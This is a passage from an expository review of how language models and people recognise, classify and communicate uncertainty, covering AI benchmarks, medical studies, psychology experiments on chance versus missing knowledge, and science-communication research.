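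### Asking the model why it is unsure

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. Each model had to answer or say whether the question or its own limits prevented it from answering. Some questions had no single answer because they were subjective or lacked a necessary fact. Others had a definite answer but were hard without a search engine or required olympiad-level mathematics. If a model failed a question that had a definite answer, the correct label was its own limits, so the correct label for a question could differ between models.

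The researchers scored each label with F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. Suppose a model fails 100 answerable questions and labels 40 of them (40%) as beyond its limits. If it also wrongly gives that label to 10 of 100 faulty questions, 40 of its 50 labels (80%) are right. F1 is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 53%.

| Model | Factual: faulty question | Factual: own limits | Maths: faulty question | Maths: own limits |
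|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8% | 48.9% | 60.2% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 29.0% | 57.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 73.2% | 53.2% | 70.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 67.9% | 40.5% | 68.1% | 0.0% |

A model that called every question faulty would score 67% for faulty questions and 0% for its own limits. Scores of about 70% for faulty questions are therefore poor. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better in mathematics, so the task is possible for a language model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more maths problems than the standard version but never correctly admitted its limits on those it failed. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning may teach models to expect that a solution exists. Newer models may do better.

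A model may score low on "own limits" because it gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt, or because it expressed doubt but gave the wrong reason. Ren and colleagues found that models mistook their own limits for problems with the question, and vice versa. One question asked which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague. Another problem compared how much chocolate two workers make but gave no amounts. Models introduced symbols for the missing numbers and then attributed their failure to their own ability.

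Older models also tended to attribute their uncertainty to an unclear question. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, built 650 cases in which a model should either search for documents, ask the user or reason for longer. The best model chose correctly in 55% of cases, while always asking the user would have been correct in 38%. When GPT-4o attributed its uncertainty to an unclear question, it was right 41% of the time. In one example, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, the search returns a page about London, and the model asks whether the user means London.

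Liu and colleagues propose that the model first write the follow-up question whose answer would help it most. If that question has one factual answer, such as how many patients recovered in a trial, the model should search. If several answers could fit, as with "What did your scan show?", it should ask the user. If the follow-up only repeats the original question, the model probably hasn't understood it and should reason longer.

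Training can help too. Ren and colleagues trained two small models on maths problems and rewarded correct labels as well as correct answers. They had made some of the problems too difficult and removed a necessary fact from others. In maths, one model's score for admitting its own limits rose from 23% to 54%, and the other's rose from 19% to 61%. The scores on factual questions also rose, although the training used only maths, so the models had learned more than the wording of the maths problems. Accuracy did not fall. When the researchers trained one of the models only on answerable problems, its score for spotting faulty maths questions fell from 69% to 21%.

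*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify an unclear question when asked to judge it, but rarely said it was unclear or asked for clarification when they had to answer it. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was clear. A chatbot that searches before it replies could therefore be less likely to ask the man about his scan.

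### Tests with medical information

In medicine, a model often has to detect when a patient's record lacks the evidence for a diagnosis. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, trained four open models to do this and called the result ConfiDx. They took hospital notes that met the official criteria for a disease and hid some of the evidence in half of them. The models had to identify the disease, classify the evidence as sufficient or insufficient, and list anything missing. For example, a diagnosis of acute liver failure requires evidence that the patient had no earlier cirrhosis.

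Before training, the best model recognised 6% of the incomplete notes in the main test. After training, the four models recognised 59% to 66%, and about three quarters of the best model's warnings were correct. The trained models were much worse at explaining the uncertainty. They identified the missing evidence 21% to 25% of the time, up from an average of 2% before training. They recognised 47% of incomplete notes on diseases absent from the training data and 50% of those from a second hospital.

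Zhou and colleagues also gave 20 published case reports to commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, along with the correct diagnosis and its criteria. These models correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 45% to 65% of the reports, compared with 80% to 90% for ConfiDx. The difference between 65% and 80% is only three reports. The commercial models are also old, and ConfiDx had trained on this task. The study is better evidence that training helps than that ConfiDx would beat a current model.

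In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. When they added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete, the models' confidence barely changed. The researchers count this as a failure, but they had not changed the questions themselves, so a model that found the information sufficient had little reason to become less confident.

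They then replaced the correct answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. However, GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%, and it was wrong with high confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. The models tended to choose a wrong answer when the right one was missing. But the test left the facts about the patient unchanged. A doctor who knew the right drug would notice that it was not on the list, rather than conclude that she lacked information. The ConfiDx tests are therefore better evidence of how models handle missing clinical facts.

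A model can drop even a correct statement of uncertainty when it rewrites a text. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) had three models summarise 1,200 medical documents for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. The documents contained 9,184 statements such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of" a condition. When a condition still appeared in the new text, the models kept the original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases, they dropped the qualifying words and stated the condition as definite. Explicitly telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the share of statements that kept their original certainty to between 43% and 63%, with worse results in the text for patients.

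The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how certain 500 of these statements were. It chose the right level out of five 78% of the time, although it had kept the right level in fewer than half of its uninstructed rewrites. This suggests that recognising uncertainty was not the main difficulty. Some of the errors may be in the benchmark's automatic labels, which reviewers found to be right 82% of the time. The levels record how certain a diagnosis is, but not why it is uncertain.

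### How evaluators grade stated uncertainty

In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing AI models, physicians labelled some of the users' messages as having reducible uncertainty, only irreducible uncertainty or none (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). Uncertainty is reducible when the user left out context or phrased something unclearly, and irreducible when medicine itself has no clear answer.

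These labels do not match the two-way split, because reducible uncertainty here means underspecification, which the user can resolve, while irreducible uncertainty can include ambiguity that a future trial might resolve. The labels also describe the user's message, so they do not on their own show whether a model recognised the kind of uncertainty.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed about whether a model's reply met a grading criterion in 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty, compared with 13.4% of cases with irreducible uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with none. The physicians therefore agreed least when information was missing, which is when a chatbot most needs to ask a question. However, the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

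Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, go further and grade the explanation itself. Their rubric, first published in September 2026, has a five-point scale for how well a model expresses uncertainty. Applied to the sore shoulder, it could look like this:

| Score | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expresses false certainty | "Physiotherapy will fix it." |
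| 2 | Hedges in general terms | "I can't be sure. Please consult a doctor." |
| 3 | Names the source of uncertainty | "I can't tell without your scan result." |
| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is known from what is missing | "Physiotherapy helps most people with this pain, but I don't know whether your tendon is torn." |
| 5 | Also explains how the source matters and suggests a next step | "About 90% recover if the tendon is inflamed and 50% if it is torn. What did your scan show?" |

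A separate scale covers whether the model asks for missing information. A model that fails to ask for an essential fact can normally score no more than 2, however many other useful questions it asks. The researchers have not yet tested whether different raters give the same scores or whether higher scores lead to better care. The rubric offers an argument for replacing generic hedges with specific explanations, but no evidence that those explanations help patients.

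### Is the stated reason the real one?

Raters can check whether a reply names a fact that is missing from the case, but they cannot tell from the text whether its absence caused the model's doubt. Jiang and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They cite a study in which models often mispredicted how changing the prompt would affect their own output. That result gives little reason to trust a model's account of its own errors.

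A language model's wording also tends to be a weak guide to how unsure it is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how decisive a model's wording is with how often its answers conflict when researchers repeat the question. On its scale, 1 means that wording and consistency match perfectly, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model can explain why it is unsure.

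One such test is to remove the stated cause of the uncertainty and see what changes. If the chatbot says it is unsure because it lacks the man's scan result, researchers can supply the result and check whether the estimate moves to 90% or 50%. If it says it knows too little about tendons, they can give it a good review article and see whether its answer improves. Chance is harder to confirm as the cause, because an estimate that stays at 70% shows only that the added information did not help, and some other measurement still might.

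A wrong label can lead the user to try the wrong remedy. If a chatbot says the question about the Wikipedia joke is vague, the user may keep rephrasing it when a search could have found the answer. If it says the chocolate problem is too hard for it, the user may try a more capable model, which cannot supply the missing number either. An unexplained "I don't know" would not have ruled out the right remedy in either case, so a chatbot should name a cause only when it has some evidence for it, such as a fact that is plainly absent from the conversation.

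### What a model can find out by itself

The medical categories differ in how much a model can fill in without help:

| Category | What the model can supply | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | A rate it learned in training | Current trial results for similar patients |
| **Ambiguity** | A hint that the evidence conflicts | A search for how many studies exist and whether they agree |
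| **Complexity** | A list of the causes that interact | The user's account of what is hard to follow |
| **Scientific issue** | The likely medical question | The user's symptoms and test results |
| **Practical issue** | Common obstacles to getting care | Local information, and what is getting in this user's way |
| **Personal issue** | Common worries about a treatment | What matters to this user |
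| **Locus** | An unreliable signal of its own gaps | A search for what researchers know, and a question about what the user knows |

The model's own signals of uncertainty are most useful as a reason to search or ask for more information. A search can show that two trials disagree, which is stronger evidence of ambiguity than the model's impression that the topic is controversial.

A chatbot can therefore often work out the kind of uncertainty by trying to reduce it. It could ask the man for his scan result and then look for trials. If the scan shows an inflamed tendon, and 90% of such patients recovered in good trials but researchers found nothing that predicted which ones, the chatbot can reasonably attribute the remaining uncertainty to chance. This takes time and can try the user's patience, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious. Oh and colleagues give the example of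 a flight-booking agent, which should ask about dates and budget if it is unsure of them before it pays for a ticket.

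## Do people distinguish chance from missing knowledge without being taught?

A chatbot that has identified why it is uncertain still has to explain this to the user. That should be easier if people already distinguish chance from missing knowledge. Psychologists have found good evidence that they do, in how they bet, speak and judge probabilities. It is less clear that people draw the line where machine learning researchers do.

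### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known evidence comes from bets that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the player doesn't know how many are red. She names a colour, draws one ball from whichever urn she prefers, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour.

Most people prefer the urn with the known mix, whether they bet on red or on black. No belief about the other urn can justify both choices. A player who avoids it for both bets acts as if she expects fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones, although the urn holds 100 balls. She could guarantee herself even odds with that urn by tossing a coin to choose her colour. If a share r of the balls is red, her chance of winning is 0.5 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r), which is 50% whatever r is.

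Researchers call this preference ambiguity aversion. The total uncertainty is 1 bit for either urn. If every mix is equally likely in the second urn, about 0.3 bits of its uncertainty are epistemic, as with the bent coin. People therefore respond to a difference in the kind of uncertainty, even when the total is the same.

*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) suggests that ambiguity aversion, the preference for betting on an urn with known odds over one with unknown odds, is a reluctance to act when relevant knowledge is missing. The paper also cites a study in which children aged four to six chose differently depending on whether a chance event was still to come or had already happened out of sight. This suggests that people can distinguish chance from missing knowledge without lessons in probability. But the bets don't show that people know what to do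 about missing knowledge, since someone can avoid an urn without asking to look inside it.

### Conflicting and imprecise information

Conflicting and imprecise information both count as ambiguity in the medical taxonomy, and usually as epistemic uncertainty in the two-way split between chance and missing knowledge. But people often dislike conflicting information more than imprecise information.

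*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared how people respond when two equally believable sources contradict each other and when the same sources agree but are vague. Although the messages were equally informative, people generally preferred the vague ones and found the conflicting sources less credible. When the outcome was negative, however, preferences were almost evenly split.

Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, asked 100 adults in the United States and Britain to imagine decisions about a medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones. Each participant read estimates from two bloggers. In one group, for example, both bloggers said that 30% to 70% of patients improved on the medicine, while in the other group, one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%. Participants who saw the conflicting figures found the bloggers less credible and had weaker preferences.

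Zhu and colleagues explain that when two sources contradict each other, people conclude that at least one is wrong and may doubt both. In a later experiment, the harm to people's preferences shrank when the researchers offset the loss of credibility.

The difference may depend on how the information is presented. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025), people chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. They treated a conflict between 25% and 75% much like a range from 25% to 75%. When they had to choose directly between the two, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. This doesn't fit easily with the result from Zhu and colleagues, whose participants each saw only one kind of information and still reacted differently. Perhaps credibility mattered more to those participants because they were judging named bloggers.

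The standard formula captures part of the difference. If a medicine's success rate is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the epistemic part is 0.12 bits. If every rate between 30% and 70% is equally likely, it is 0.04 bits. But the formula has no term for the trust that sources lose when they contradict each other. A chatbot that reports that two trials disagree may therefore also need to explain why, for example that one enrolled older patients.

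### "I'm 90% sure" and "there's a 90% chance"

*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) opens with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama called it "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either there or not, so the doubt about his presence came from missing knowledge. The raid could also go wrong by chance.

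In their account, people make independent judgements of how knowable and how random an event is. A football match can seem both highly knowable and highly random, because knowing the teams helps predict the result but luck still matters. This differs from the standard formula, in which, for a given total uncertainty, a larger epistemic part means a smaller aleatoric part.

Ülkümen and colleagues tested whether ordinary language reflects these judgements. They collected 965 expressions of uncertainty published in the *New York Times* in 2008 and 2009. Of these, 361 used "sure", "confident" or "certain", and 604 used "chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability". Two coders who did not know the hypothesis recorded what each statement was about and what it was based on.

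| Type of statement | "Sure" words | "Chance" words |
|---|---|---|
| About a past event | 55% | 45% |
| About a future event | 29% | 71% |
| From intuition, or no stated basis | 49% | 51% |
| From trends or facts | 21% | 79% |
| From calculation or logic | 6% | 94% |
| Speaker could partly influence the event | 79% | 21% |
| Speaker had no control over the event | 31% | 69% |

The pattern matches the theory, since past events are knowable in principle and calculations often rely on frequencies. The researchers also checked all 31 ways of sorting the words into two groups, and their own grouping fitted the coders' records best.

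In a further study, 154 students chose which phrase sounded more natural for events such as a team reaching a championship game. They also rated how knowable and how random each event was, on scales from 1 to 7. Each extra point for knowability made students about 3 percentage points more likely to choose "sure", and each extra point for randomness made them about 2 percentage points less likely to. These effects are small. Students also chose "sure" for 62% of the events they rated as more than 50% probable, but for only 32% of the others. A listener who hears "sure" may therefore be learning that the speaker expects the event to happen.

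Listeners also drew the expected conclusions. The researchers showed 128 students pairs of statements with the same percentage, such as one player who is "70% sure" he will win a poker tournament and another who thinks there is "a 70% chance". The students decided which speaker was probably thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of everyone in the tournament. The 105 students in the main analysis gave an average of 7.8 answers out of 10 that matched the theory, while guessing would average 5.

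Those results are correlations, but an experiment with 299 students found that wording can also influence thought. Participants judged whether their friend Tom had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. They had a vague or a clearer impression of seeing the cap, and knew that Tom wore one either a few times a week or almost every day. Half completed the sentence "I am __% sure", and half gave a percentage chance. The impression influenced the "sure" group more, and Tom's habits influenced the "chance" group more. The two phrases produced similar percentages overall, and each of these shifts explained only about 3% to 4% of the variation in answers.

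### How the perceived kind changes people's judgements

Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, studied how far people's probabilities are from 50%. They expected people to give more extreme probabilities for events that seem knowable, because evidence seems a better guide to them. Being somewhat stronger than an opponent, for instance, matters more in chess than in a hand of poker.

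They first asked 75 basketball fans about three upcoming games. Some fans read about a single game, while others also saw the dates of other games between the same teams, which was meant to remind them that results vary. For a game between Chicago and Detroit, fans put Chicago's chance of winning at an average of 72% in the single-game version and 63% in the version with other dates.

In a larger study, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games and rated how knowable some of the results were. For each extra point on the seven-point knowability scale, their probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. Another 205 people answered questions on 12 topics. Their probabilities were on average 36 points from 50% when they compared the sizes of two oceans, but only 10 points from 50% for a football match between Italy and Germany.

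The ocean question might simply have been easier. To allow for this, the researchers also asked people how strong the evidence was for each side, such as how good each team was. They then used the model

p / (1 − p) = (s₁ / s₂)ᵏ,

where p is the judged probability, s₁ and s₂ are the two strengths, and k measures how much a person lets a difference in strength affect her judgement. When k is 0, she always says 50%. Across the 12 topics, k was higher for those that people considered more knowable, with a correlation of 0.88.

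In a study of 199 people, researchers asked which of two cities had been warmer, either on average over the past year or on one arbitrary day. The estimated k was 2.17 for the year and 1.53 for the day. Someone who rated one city as twice as warm as the other would therefore give it an 82% probability of having been warmer over the year and 74% on the day. This difference makes sense because the weather on one day varies more than a yearly average.

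The last study tested whether a change of attitude was enough to change people's probabilities. Before answering questions about the weather, 100 students predicted a series of letters. The researchers told half of them to look for a pattern and told the other half that the order was random. On the weather questions, students who had looked for a pattern gave probabilities 2.9 points more extreme than the others did. But they did not rate the weather as significantly more knowable, so it is unclear whether a change in perceived knowability caused the effect.

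More extreme judgements were not reliably more or less accurate overall. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), so lower is better. It can be divided into

Brier score = variance + calibration error − resolution.

The variance depends on the events, not on the forecaster. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so someone who says 50% for every game has zero resolution. People who saw events as more knowable had better resolution but worse calibration, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing events as knowable tended to help on easy questions, where people are often underconfident, and to hurt on hard ones, where they are often overconfident.

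### Wording an AI's answer

These studies suggest that a chatbot should not use "I'm 70% sure" and "there's a 70% chance" interchangeably. If the figure for the sore shoulder comes from large trials, "about a 70% chance" gives the man the right idea. If the fact is settled but the chatbot recalls it unreliably, "I'm about 70% sure" would be better, because "about a 70% chance" may suggest statistics that the chatbot doesn't have.

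Ülkümen and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which the pronoun affected where people placed the uncertainty. "I am" made them think of uncertainty in the speaker's mind, while "it is" made them think of uncertainty in the world. Separately, the choice between "certain" and "probability" affected whether they thought of something knowable or something random. A chatbot that says "It is 70% certain" could therefore make a gap in its own knowledge sound like a gap in everyone's knowledge.

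The speakers in these studies were people, and the newspaper study deliberately left out predictions by machines. Listeners may not think a chatbot has a feeling of knowing. Even for human speakers, more than a fifth of the students' answers in the matching task went against the theory. The man also would not learn from either phrase that the trials disagree or that the chatbot needs his scan result. Careful wording can avoid a misleading hint, but the chatbot still has to state the reason for its uncertainty.

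### What clinicians want from an unsure AI

Clinicians also respond differently to an AI's uncertainty depending on the reason given for it. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians. They imagined an AI agent that prescribes by itself but passes a case to them when its confidence is low. In scenario A, several drugs were reasonable and the evidence did not clearly favour one. In scenario B, the AI's training data contained few patients like this one. The paper calls A aleatoric and B epistemic, but the clinicians were not shown these terms.

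Of those who answered, 59.8% said the two scenarios needed fundamentally different approaches to the review. Another 9.8% saw only minor differences, 22.7% would have approached both in the same way, and the rest were unsure. The clinicians also chose what the AI should show them:

| What the AI should show | Scenario A: no clear best drug | Scenario B: few similar patients in training |
|---|---|---|
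| Competing drug options, with the AI's relative confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Both shifts are too large to be explained by chance. LaRocco and colleagues had predicted them, arguing that an AI should not show a recommendation without a sound basis, because clinicians tend to defer to AI advice even when it is wrong. But no option won a majority in scenario B, and more than a third of the clinicians still wanted a ranked list of drugs from an AI that had data on few similar patients.

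The survey is weaker evidence that clinicians distinguish chance from missing knowledge. In the medical taxonomy, scenario A is a case of ambiguity rather than chance, because researchers could run a trial to compare the drugs. The scenarios differ more clearly in locus, or who lacks the knowledge, which is the whole profession in A and the AI in B. A clinician in scenario B may know something useful that the AI doesn't, so it makes sense for her to look at the patient's data herself. The scenarios can also overlap, because patients who are rare in training data are often rare in clinical trials too.

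The clinicians saw both scenarios together, and the researchers asked whether the differences should change their approach. This encourages people to look for a difference they might not notice in a busy clinic, where cases arrive one at a time. The survey also stated each reason, so it didn't test whether clinicians could work out the reason themselves.

The researchers recruited participants through email lists, and most came from a single hospital system. People who replied may have had stronger views on AI than their colleagues. The main limitation is that the survey recorded only what clinicians said they wanted. Nobody treated a patient or chose a drug in the survey, so it cannot show whether withholding a recommendation in scenario B would lead to better prescriptions.

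### Do users notice when an AI is random?

People can also be uncertain about how an AI system will behave. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. The researchers then asked another 20 what it means to feel able to predict one. One person said that the same input should always give the same output, and that the system would become more predictable with experience. The researchers linked the first remark to aleatoric uncertainty and the second to epistemic uncertainty.

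They sorted such remarks into three groups, adding "effective" predictability, a general sense of knowing what the system will do. From these they developed a questionnaire in which users rate six statements from 1 to 7. For example, users rate whether the system's behaviour has a consistent pattern and whether they have seen enough responses to predict it. In a test with 200 people, the answers were consistent with three related factors but also with a single overall one. The remarks therefore fit the two-way split only loosely, and the researchers themselves did the sorting.

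A second test, also with 200 people, used a program that classifies texts as positive or negative. When the researchers made the program more random, users became worse at predicting its answers but did not rate it as less predictable. When the program explained its answers, the ratings changed, but users' predictions were no more or less accurate. People can describe randomness clearly and still fail to notice it in a system they are using. A user who sees a chatbot give two different answers to the same question may not realise that its settings are the cause.

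### From intuition to technical labels

These findings support telling people why something is uncertain, but offer little support for using the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". The clinicians responded to descriptions such as few similar patients in the training data, and the students inferred a speaker's reasoning from the words "sure" and "chance". If people already grasp the difference in ordinary language, a technical term is an extra thing to learn and is less informative. "Epistemic", for example, would cover both scenario B and a fact the chatbot could look up in seconds.

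The intuitive distinction also differs slightly from the technical one. People treat a disagreement between sources differently from an imprecise estimate, and they can see the same event as both knowable and random. They can misjudge what is random, as they did when severe reactions to allopurinol seemed to be bad luck. A chatbot that relied on its users' sense of what is random would repeat such mistakes.

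Finding out whether a stated reason helps people act well requires experiments that compare answers with and without one. Researchers have run some of these experiments with public messages and with users of AI.

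## Does naming the kind of uncertainty help patients and the public?

People usually notice stated uncertainty in a public message, but in most experiments the kind of uncertainty made little difference to how much they trusted the message or what they planned to do. Few of these experiments tested whether people understood what was unknown, or why.

### How researchers have used the medical taxonomy

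Researchers have mostly used the taxonomy of Han, Klein and Arora to study and teach professionals. In *Dealing with uncertain results from chromosomal microarray and exome sequencing*, Lewis, Hammond and colleagues (2021) used it to plan and analyse interviews with 31 clinicians and laboratory scientists in six countries who report or explain genetic tests during pregnancy. Exome sequencing, one of these tests, finds a variant of unknown significance in about 4% to 20% of cases. The professionals described similar uncertainties in every country but differed in how they handled them, including whether they reported these variants, so recognising the kind of uncertainty did not settle what to do about it.

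In *It's okay to not know …*, 30 people who help train health professionals learned the taxonomy in 90-minute sessions and applied it to two role-played scenes. In one, a medical student has had a difficult interview with an elderly patient. The participants listed what she might be unsure about, such as whether the interview will affect her progress (probability), whether the patient's behaviour is a psychiatric symptom (ambiguity) and whether he can consent (complexity). The researchers concluded that the taxonomy helped participants see how many uncertainties students face. But no comparison group discussed the scenes without it, so an ordinary discussion might have produced a list just as long.

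Other researchers have used the taxonomy to organise reviews and interviews, as in the studies of rare diseases and prostate screening. None of these studies tested whether patients understand more when a clinician uses it. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning clinicians either to use the taxonomy as a checklist or to talk to patients as usual, then asking the patients what is still unknown, why, and who might be able to find out. The closest experiments so far test one category at a time or use other classifications.

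### Chance and imprecise risks

Researchers have tried to show patients that a risk involves chance by using icon arrays, pictures of perhaps 100 figures in which the coloured ones represent people who get a disease. Scattering the coloured figures instead of grouping them suggests that nobody can predict who will be affected. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for designers of decision aids, describes a small number of studies in which such methods had no significant effect on how large people thought the risk was. In one study, showing randomness made people less sure about the estimate, but there was little evidence on whether patients understood the uncertainty better.

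Paul Han, the taxonomy's lead author, has also studied ambiguity by giving people imprecise estimates of cancer risk. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) summarises this work. In focus groups with 48 American adults, most people found a colon cancer risk of between 5% and 13% more worrying than a risk of 9%. Others felt the opposite or saw no difference. The midpoint of the range is also 9%, so if every value in it is equally likely, a higher average risk cannot explain the extra worry.

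Han and colleagues then compared a range with a single figure in experiments. A range written as text increased people's worry and perceived risk, while a range shown on a bar graph decreased both. In a follow-up experiment, they found no significant difference between text alone and text combined with a graph. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also links low optimism to more worry about ranges.

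These results show that the same ambiguity can alarm or reassure people depending on how it is presented, but they do not show which presentation people understood better. Someone who worries more may have misread the range as a higher risk or correctly understood that her risk could be as high as 13%.

Some medical researchers think patients should not always see this second layer of uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) uses the example of a patient with a 30% risk of dying within five years. A doctor might explain that of 100 people like him, 30 would die within five years and 70 would not. The patient already has to cope with not knowing which group he will be in, and a range around the 30% gives him something else to interpret, so the paper advises against showing the range by default. The concern about overload is reasonable, but it matters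 less when the range includes a value that would change the patient's decision. The woman with breast cancer who would accept treatment only if it had at least a 15% chance of helping her needs to know that her 20% could really be 10%.

### Gaps, imprecision and disagreement

Researchers in science communication have compared more kinds of uncertainty than medical researchers have. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, distinguish four:

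- deficient uncertainty, when knowledge is missing;
- technical uncertainty, when a measurement or estimate is imprecise;
- scientific uncertainty, when a finding is provisional, as all findings in science are;
- consensus uncertainty, when experts or studies disagree.

In one experiment, 2,247 American adults read a simulated news article about climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food, or injuries from vibrating farm machinery. Each article included one of the four kinds of uncertainty or none. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, how credible its source was, and whether they intended to act on it. Only disagreement produced a consistent pattern of negative effects, and these were small.

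Their review of 48 experiments, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, supports the same conclusion. Disagreement accounted for most of the negative effects and never had a positive one. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. This fits the evidence that people find sources who contradict each other less credible than sources who agree on a vague estimate.

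*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 71 studies with 62,895 participants. It merged deficient and scientific uncertainty into one category called epistemic, a word that has a different meaning in machine learning. The table gives the average effect of stating each kind of uncertainty, compared with a message that did not state it.

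| Uncertainty in the message | Perceived uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in knowledge | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.05 (unclear) | −0.07 (unclear) |
| Expert disagreement | 0.41 | −0.08 (unclear) | −0.12 | −0.12 (unclear) |
| Technical imprecision | 0.13 | −0.06 (unclear) | −0.15 | 0.04 (unclear) |

"Unclear" marks effects that were not statistically significant. The numbers are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary:

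d = (average with uncertainty − average without) / standard deviation.

An effect of 0.09 is very small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.3. If researchers picked one person at random from each group, and ratings followed a bell curve, the person who had read about a gap in knowledge would give the higher credibility rating about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. For the largest effect on attitudes, −0.15, the person who had not read about the imprecision would have the more favourable attitude about 54% of the time.

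The contrast between kinds is also weaker than it first appears, because the clear positive effect is on credibility while the clear negative effects are on attitudes. For each outcome, the estimates for the three kinds are close and their margins of error overlap. The estimated effect of imprecision on attitudes comes from only three results, so it is a poor reason to reject Gustafson and Rice's conclusion that imprecision does no harm. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation they describe as preliminary, which is that people may blame gaps in knowledge on the difficulty of the subject, but blame imprecision and disagreement on the scientists.

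When Guo and colleagues combined all three kinds of uncertainty, stating uncertainty slightly reduced credibility in studies of health (−0.08) but had no clear effect in studies of technology or the environment. The effect on health messages is about as small as the others, so it gives little reason to hide uncertainty from patients.

None of the four outcomes in this meta-analysis measures comprehension. Perceived uncertainty comes closest, but people can feel less sure without knowing whether the experts disagree or the data are missing. All three kinds of uncertainty are also forms of ambiguity in the medical taxonomy, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether it helps to tell people that an outcome depends on chance, or that they are struggling because the matter is complex.

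### Trust in the source

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust. Officials and scientists often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit doubt, but doing so made no significant difference in 23 of the studies. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws.

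Many studies in this field have a problem with their comparison message. If one group reads that physiotherapy "probably" helps, the other group could read that it "helps" or that it "certainly helps". The first comparison tests the effect of mentioning uncertainty, while the second also tests the effect of claiming certainty. Dries and colleagues found studies that used each kind of comparison. Most studies also used invented sources, so participants had no earlier experience of them.

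An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) examined whether people react differently to stated uncertainty when the evidence supports what they already believe. The researchers expected uncertainty to lower these people's trust in the evidence and its source. For example, someone already convinced that a vaccine is safe may be annoyed when an official mentions uncertainty about a study that supports her view.

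Most experiments also end before participants learn whether the message was right. During the pandemic, some experts argued that scientists and officials had overstated their confidence and that the public trusted them less when the evidence shifted (Undark, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 2024). *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 800 people, who read a fictitious statement from a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. In one version, the authority mentioned no uncertainty. In the others, it said that the finding was uncertain but gave no reason, that the estimate was imprecise, or that the data did not yet include all patients.

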